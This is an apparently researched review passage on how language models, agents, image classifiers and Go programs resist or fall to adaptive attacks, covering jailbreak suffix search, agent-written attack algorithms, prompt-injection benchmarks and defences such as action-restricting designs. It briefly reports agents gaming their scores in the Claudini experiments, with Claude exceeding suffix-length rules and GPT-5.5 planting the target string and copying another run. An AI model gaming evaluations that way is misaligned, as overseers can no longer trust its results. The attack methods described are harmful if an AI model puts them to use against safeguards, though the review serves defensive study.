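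Another argument for optimism is that text gives the attacker less freedom. Asked about this after his talk, Carlini compared an image with a million continuous values to a prompt of perhaps a thousand words, each chosen from about 100,000 possible tokens. He agreed that this might make defence a lot easier, though harder to check.

Whether an attacker has more options with text than with images depends on how much of the prompt they can change. If there are 100,000 tokens to choose from, a 20-token suffix has about 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions, far fewer than the 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions of a CIFAR-10 image. A whole prompt of 1,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, which is more than the image has, though most of them are gibberish and searching them is slow.

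Jain and colleagues found better evidence that the narrower choice matters. Suffixes from Zou's search usually look like gibberish, so the team tried rejecting text that a language model rates as improbable, and this filter caught essentially every suffix. They then changed the search to favor probable text as well. Carlini and Wagner had beaten image detectors by optimizing for two goals at once, but that didn't work here. Putting more weight on probable text got 20% of the suffixes past the stricter version of the filter, but any further increase made the attack useless.

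That filter also rejected about one in ten ordinary requests. It detects strange text, which only some attacks contain. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, language models and people wrote attacks in fluent prose, so the filter would have caught few of them.

The third argument is that newer models are harder to attack. In 2023, Zou and colleagues made several suffixes on open models and tried them on closed ones. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 but 46.9% to GPT-4, and for 47.9% of requests to the first Claude but 2.1% to Claude 2. The researchers warned against reading too much into these differences, because they had made the suffixes partly on Vicuna. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so the suffixes were likely to work best on GPT-3.5.

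More recent evidence partly supports the claim. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models classified it that way. All three models resisted most attacks, and disguising requests in a fixed way almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that repeatedly revised their prompts, and robustness did not improve steadily across versions.

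Rando and colleagues accept that models may be improving against typical attacks but think they have barely improved against the worst ones. The difference matters because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer notices and blocks them first.

### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

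If the main obstacle to good attacks is the expert work they take, AI agents could remove it. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that coding assistants such as Claude Code can read a defence's code, find its hidden prompts and assumptions, and write attacks tailored to it. Attacks written this way raised success rates by up to 50–60% against three defences, including MELON and Data Sentinel.

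*Claudini* (2026), first released in March, had agents invent attack algorithms instead of individual attacks. The agent, which was Claude Opus 4.6 in most experiments, received the code and results of more than 30 published methods, most of them descendants of Zou's suffix search. It then repeatedly proposed a new algorithm, wrote it, tested it within a fixed computing budget and studied the result.

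The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The test used 40 requests the agent had not seen, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best published algorithm made the model label 47.5% of them as safe, while the best algorithms from two separate runs of the agent reached 75% and 80%.

In another experiment, the agent developed its algorithms on three small models, trying to make them output random strings of tokens. It never saw the eventual target, Meta-SecAlign-70B, a large model trained to resist prompt injection. The researchers then used the best algorithm for prompt injection against that model, and counted a success when it output a fixed word instead of carrying out the user's instruction. The new algorithm succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best published method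 after automatic tuning. It succeeded 84% of the time on a version of the model with 8 billion weights.

The agents mostly combined parts of published algorithms and adjusted the settings, and Claude did far worse when it started with only Zou's method. These recombined algorithms still beat every published one, which suggests that earlier tests had underestimated what suffix search can do.

*Claudini* proposes that any new defence should withstand attacks that agents develop in this way. This would automate at least part of the adaptive testing that Tramèr and colleagues had thought only people could do, and reviewers could ask for the results.

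Passing such a test would not show that a defence is robust, just as passing AutoAttack does not. The algorithms need the model's weights, so they can't run directly on a closed model. They also search only for short suffixes that force a chosen output, not for the persuasive, readable prompts that people used to break every scenario in the 2025 competition.

The agents also need supervision. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude stopped improving its algorithm and began to game the score, for example by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed and starting each attack from the previous best answer. GPT-5.5 noticed that it could place the target string in the starting input, and later copied from a Claude run on the same computers. Claude's tricks greatly improved its development score but did not help on unseen targets, so anyone using agents to test a defence needs to keep some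 targets hidden from them.

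## Do scale, longer reasoning or surrounding safeguards solve it?

Larger models, longer reasoning and protective software around a model can all make attacks fail more often, but none has made a general-purpose model reliably resistant to an attacker who adapts. These measures can greatly reduce the average failure rate, which is the share of a given set of attacks that succeed. They may still barely improve worst-case robustness, which depends on the best attack anyone can find, because an attacker needs only one method that still works.

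### Larger models and more data

On CIFAR-10, scaling laws predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computation developers use. Zimmerli and colleagues looked for a similar law in their 36 ImageNet models. Ten times as much training data went with an attack success rate about 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many weights with a rate about 13.4 points lower. The line they fitted to the data is

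attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

By this formula, going from 1.2 million training images to 22 billion lowers the attack success rate only from about 36% to 23%. Part of that drop may come from model size, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. The choice of images mattered too. The most robust model came from the DINOv2 family, and models trained on about 155 times as much data did no better.

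These figures are averages over fixed changes such as blur, which nobody designed to fool a particular model. An average is the right measure for a camera that has to work in fog, but it is a poor guide to what a deliberate attacker could achieve, because an attacker searches for the model's weak spots.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights into classifiers, for example of spam, and attacked them with Zou and colleagues' suffix search. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that compared the lengths of two words.

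Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, the researchers attacked 200 new examples and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. Five rounds cut the attack's success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. The larger models kept most of this robustness when the attacker's text moved from the end of the prompt to a point nine tenths of the way through, but no model reliably resisted it at the beginning.

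Howe and colleagues also measured how much computation an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender trains for longer. At every model size, doubling the defender's computation less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. But larger models started from a better position, so Howe and colleagues think defence could eventually take less computation than attack. Their forecast is based on automated attacks against classifiers with at most about 12 billion weights, but people often find better attacks on chatbots than suffix search does.

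### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Even programs that play the board game Go better than any human can make foolish mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary trained to beat KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program. The adversary loses to amateurs, yet it won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. It gets KataGo to surround a small group of the adversary's stones, then captures the whole surrounding ring, which KataGo wrongly judges to be safe. One of the researchers learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

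KataGo chooses its moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Its search is measured in visits, and 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play. The ring attack could still win when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs and trained new adversaries against each. These adversaries could query KataGo's network but did not have its weights. The table gives the percentage of games that a new adversary won.

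| Repair | Adversary's wins | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, up to December 2023 | 91 | 512 |
| The same, up to May 2024 | 56 | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42 | 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network | 78 | 65,536 |

KataGo's developer first repaired the program by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. The new adversary in the first row found another weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture. Training this adversary took 6% of the computation used to train KataGo. The developer added examples of the new attack to the practice games, but a variant of the ring attack with a larger ring beat the updated program.

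For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and retraining KataGo against it. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries but not the last one. A separate adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% of its games at 512 visits, though training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program. At 4,096 visits it won 4%, so the repair made attacks harder.

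For the last repair, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the weakness came from convolutional networks, the type that KataGo uses. They trained a professional-strength Go program that used a vision transformer instead, and it had the same weakness. Even the original adversary, with no retraining, won 2.5% of its games against the new program at 512 visits.

Robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in most settings. The attacker can play only legal moves, and a more robust player plays ordinary games no worse. People can also explain the defence against rings to a beginner. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, but finding enough different attacks to train on took 18 times as much as retraining the program.

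KataGo's average strength is enough for studying ordinary games, but it would not be enough in a match for money against an opponent who had read the paper.

### Longer reasoning

More search usually lowered the Go adversaries' win rates. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and a developer can similarly let them write more. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI on o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*.

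In the main experiments, each model received a mathematics problem and a marked block of text it was told to ignore. The attacker controlled the block and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. One attack filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour. For any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. Longer reasoning also helped against a second language model that rewrote its attack up to 25 times, learning from each failure. In another test, the researchers planted instructions in web pages that the model read, and the success rate reached zero in most settings.

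The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks. Longer reasoning also improves ordinary answers, whereas adversarial training usually makes them somewhat worse. But there were four important exceptions:

- **Harmful requests.** An attacker that could reword a request succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguity, since a question with no sign of bad intent may be one the model is right to answer.
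- **Direct control of token vectors.** An attacker with the weights who could insert arbitrary vectors soon succeeded almost every time. Longer reasoning helped when the vectors had to be of normal length, but enough of them still worked.
- **Images.** On pictures altered by up to 16/255 to fool other models, the attack success rate against a version of o1 that reads images fell only from 46% to 39%.
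- **Attacks on the reasoning itself.** One prompt got o1-mini to reason less, which made it easier to fool. A developer can watch for unusually short reasoning.

Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how long it would reason. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three settings in between. If every attempt at a given setting was equally likely to succeed, the success rate fell from about 9% to 4.4%, and someone who made 50 attempts at the highest setting would still succeed at least once about 90% of the time. Halving the rate is useful against casual misuse, or if the developer suspends accounts after a few failures, but it offers little protection against a persistent attacker who needs only one answer.

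### Reasoning helps most when a model is already robust

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, offer an explanation for the poor results on images. Reasoning can help a model apply a rule such as "trust the text over the picture", but only if the model can still interpret the altered input well enough to apply it. They therefore predicted that extra computation would help robust models most.

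The researchers tested this on three versions of LLaVA-v1.5, a small open vision-language model: one with no adversarial training, one with light training at 2/255, and one with heavy training at 8/255. They used PGD, with full access to the weights, to try to make each model give a wrong answer about an object's colour, shape or texture, such as calling a football a cube. They also added a correct description of the object to the prompt, told the model to trust it over the picture, and repeated the description to use more computation. The table gives the average number of PGD steps the attack needed at a budget of 64/255.

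| Adversarial training | No description | Description repeated five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 63.2 |

At a budget of 16/255, the attack never succeeded against the heavily trained model within the 100-step limit. The lightly trained model also benefited more at this budget, with the number of attack steps rising from 18.8 to 27.2.

The results support the prediction, but they measure how long attacks are delayed more than how safe the models are. An attacker with the weights can easily run 63 steps instead of 25, and McDonald and colleagues ended every attack after 100 steps. In the football example, the attack succeeded against the heavily trained model only by making the ball look like a cube, so "cube" was arguably a fair answer.

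Repeating a sentence is also only a rough substitute for reasoning. In another experiment, the researchers asked models to reason step by step about 200 pictures altered to fool other models. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 73.0% for the heavily trained model and from 38.0% to 44.5% for the untrained one. The difference between the two gains is weak evidence because the test used only 200 pictures. A much larger model with 90 billion weights and no such training barely improved, from 27.0% to 27.5%, though it had to choose among 1,000 labels instead of 30.

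Heavy adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures. With step-by-step reasoning, the heavily trained model scored 72.5% on them and the model without adversarial training scored 82.0%. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how often the model will receive altered pictures.

### When attackers can see the reasoning

OpenAI's results assume that the attacker sees only the final answer. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 open models whose reasoning anyone can read. The researchers set the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a limit, or by adding "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop early.

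Longer reasoning again helped, judging by final answers alone. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to about 75%. Its resistance to harmful requests hardly changed, which agrees with OpenAI's results.

The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning itself. For one 14-billion-weight model, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of the attacker's content fell from about 90% to below 20%. The explanation is partly arithmetic. If each token has a probability p of revealing something it should not, the chance of at least one such token in L tokens is

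1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With p at one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who plants an instruction in a document usually wants to change the model's final action, so it does little harm if the model only mentions the instruction in its reasoning. But a secret key or dangerous instructions are just as useful to an attacker in the reasoning as in the answer.

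Hiding the reasoning still leaves some risk, because some models call outside tools while they reason. When Wu and colleagues simulated this with an open model, its resistance to unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. They also describe a competition in which participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

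### Classifiers and limits on repeated queries

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add other software around it. An input classifier checks a request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos.

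A classifier scores each request, and the developer decides how high the score must be for the system to block it. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest will stop about 5,000 harmless requests. A stricter setting might catch 99 but stop 20,000 harmless ones. Anthropic said in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 that it had chosen a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless work.

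Several layers of safeguards can protect much better than one. If an attack had a 10% chance of passing each of three layers, and the chances were independent, it would pass all three 0.1% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because wording that misleads one language model may mislead another. Classifiers are also trained models and have their own adversarial examples. Nasr and colleagues broke four of them using confidence scores that a company could keep secret.

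Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, though a better attack may still exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that experts and attack programs can still consistently get around the safeguards of leading models, and cites a study that found more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 deployed systems. It adds that developers have greatly increased the effort required. The extra effort is often enough to stop someone acting on impulse, but it is less likely to stop a well-funded group seeking help with a weapon.

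Limits on repeated queries reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a limit of 20 keeps the overall chance to about 18%. Attackers can get around a limit by opening more accounts or by developing the attack on another model. Limits on users also do little against prompt injection, because the agents that read the planted text belong to the victims, not the attacker.

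### Restricting what an agent may do

Some designs limit the damage a planted instruction can do if it misleads the model. The software uses only the user's request, not the web pages, emails and files the agent reads, to decide which actions the agent may take. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, the software blocks the agent from sending an email, even if an instruction on the page has misled it into trying. Stricter designs also track where each piece of information came from, so an agent might be allowed to quote a web page in a report but not to take a bank account number from it.

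Like a certificate for an image classifier, such a rule covers every attack of a stated kind, including ones nobody has thought of, but only if the software has derived the right permissions.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ten defences, four of which restrict the agent in this way. Earlier benchmarks mostly used fixed, handwritten injections. In AutoDojo, a language model reviews which injections have worked so far, suggests possible reasons the others failed, and writes a new one. This process repeats for six rounds, and each injection is tested on several user requests. The attacker receives only each injection's success rate and no information about which defence is in place. The table gives attack success rates (%) for agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

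| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters text | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| DataFilter | Filters text | 12.6 | 33.4 |
| ProtectAI | Filters text | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions, with a language model as judge | 2.6 | 6.4 |

AutoDojo succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% of the time against Progent, which restricts the agent's use of tools. CaMeL and ROPE, which track where information came from, also resisted it well, and Ma and colleagues judge CaMeL the most effective overall.

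The filters failed most often when the user left the choice of action to outside material, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. PIGuard let through 54.2% of attacks on such requests, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. A planted task on a to-do list doesn't need to look like an attack, so a filter has little to detect. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request.

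This protection can make an agent less useful. Agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks with PIGuard and ProtectAI. DRIFT lowered the completion rate by 18 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini and by 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL reduced it the most on four of the five models tested, while Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most 7 points.

AutoDojo is also a fairly weak attacker because it makes only six attempts to improve each injection, so its results are strong evidence against the filters but weaker evidence for the designs that survived. Four of the six researchers behind AutoDojo also designed ROPE, so an outside test of that defence would be valuable.

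A newer design, *APEX* (2026), reports an attack success rate of 0% on five benchmarks and 0.56% on a sixth. Before the agent reads any untrusted material, APEX turns the user's request into a fixed contract that lists the permitted actions and where each detail may come from. When the agent proposes an action, APEX checks whether the contract and the records of earlier steps justify it. It also replaces some untrusted text with unique markers that no legitimate step should pass on. A marker in a proposed action shows that the agent has used information it should not have.

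APEX also stopped every adaptive attack that its designers tried, but many image defences passed their designers' tests and were later broken by other researchers, so it still needs independent testing. APEX's guarantee assumes that the contract reflects what the user meant, and it doesn't cover harm within the permissions the user gave. For example, if a user asks for a reply based on an email thread, an attacker who wrote part of the thread can still influence the reply.

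A low average attack success rate is enough for an agent that drafts text for a person to check, because the person can discard a bad draft. An agent that can move money or delete files without asking needs a firm limit on those actions, because a single successful attack may do irreversible damage.

### Results from Anthropic's system cards

Developers publish test results for new models in system cards, and Anthropic's 2026 cards report progress on prompt injection. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate so far on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic also found Sonnet 5 more resistant than Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark. A commentary on the September card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), notes a further improvement.

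Adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

The newer model's rate of 0.41% is about a fifth of the older one's 2.09%. For a user whose agent reads one malicious file, that is a large reduction in risk. But if each attempt independently had a 0.41% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 99% at the older model's rate. Successes probably cluster in a few weak scenarios. Most scenarios would then be safer than this calculation implies, but a few would be much less safe, and an attacker who could choose the scenario would choose one of those.
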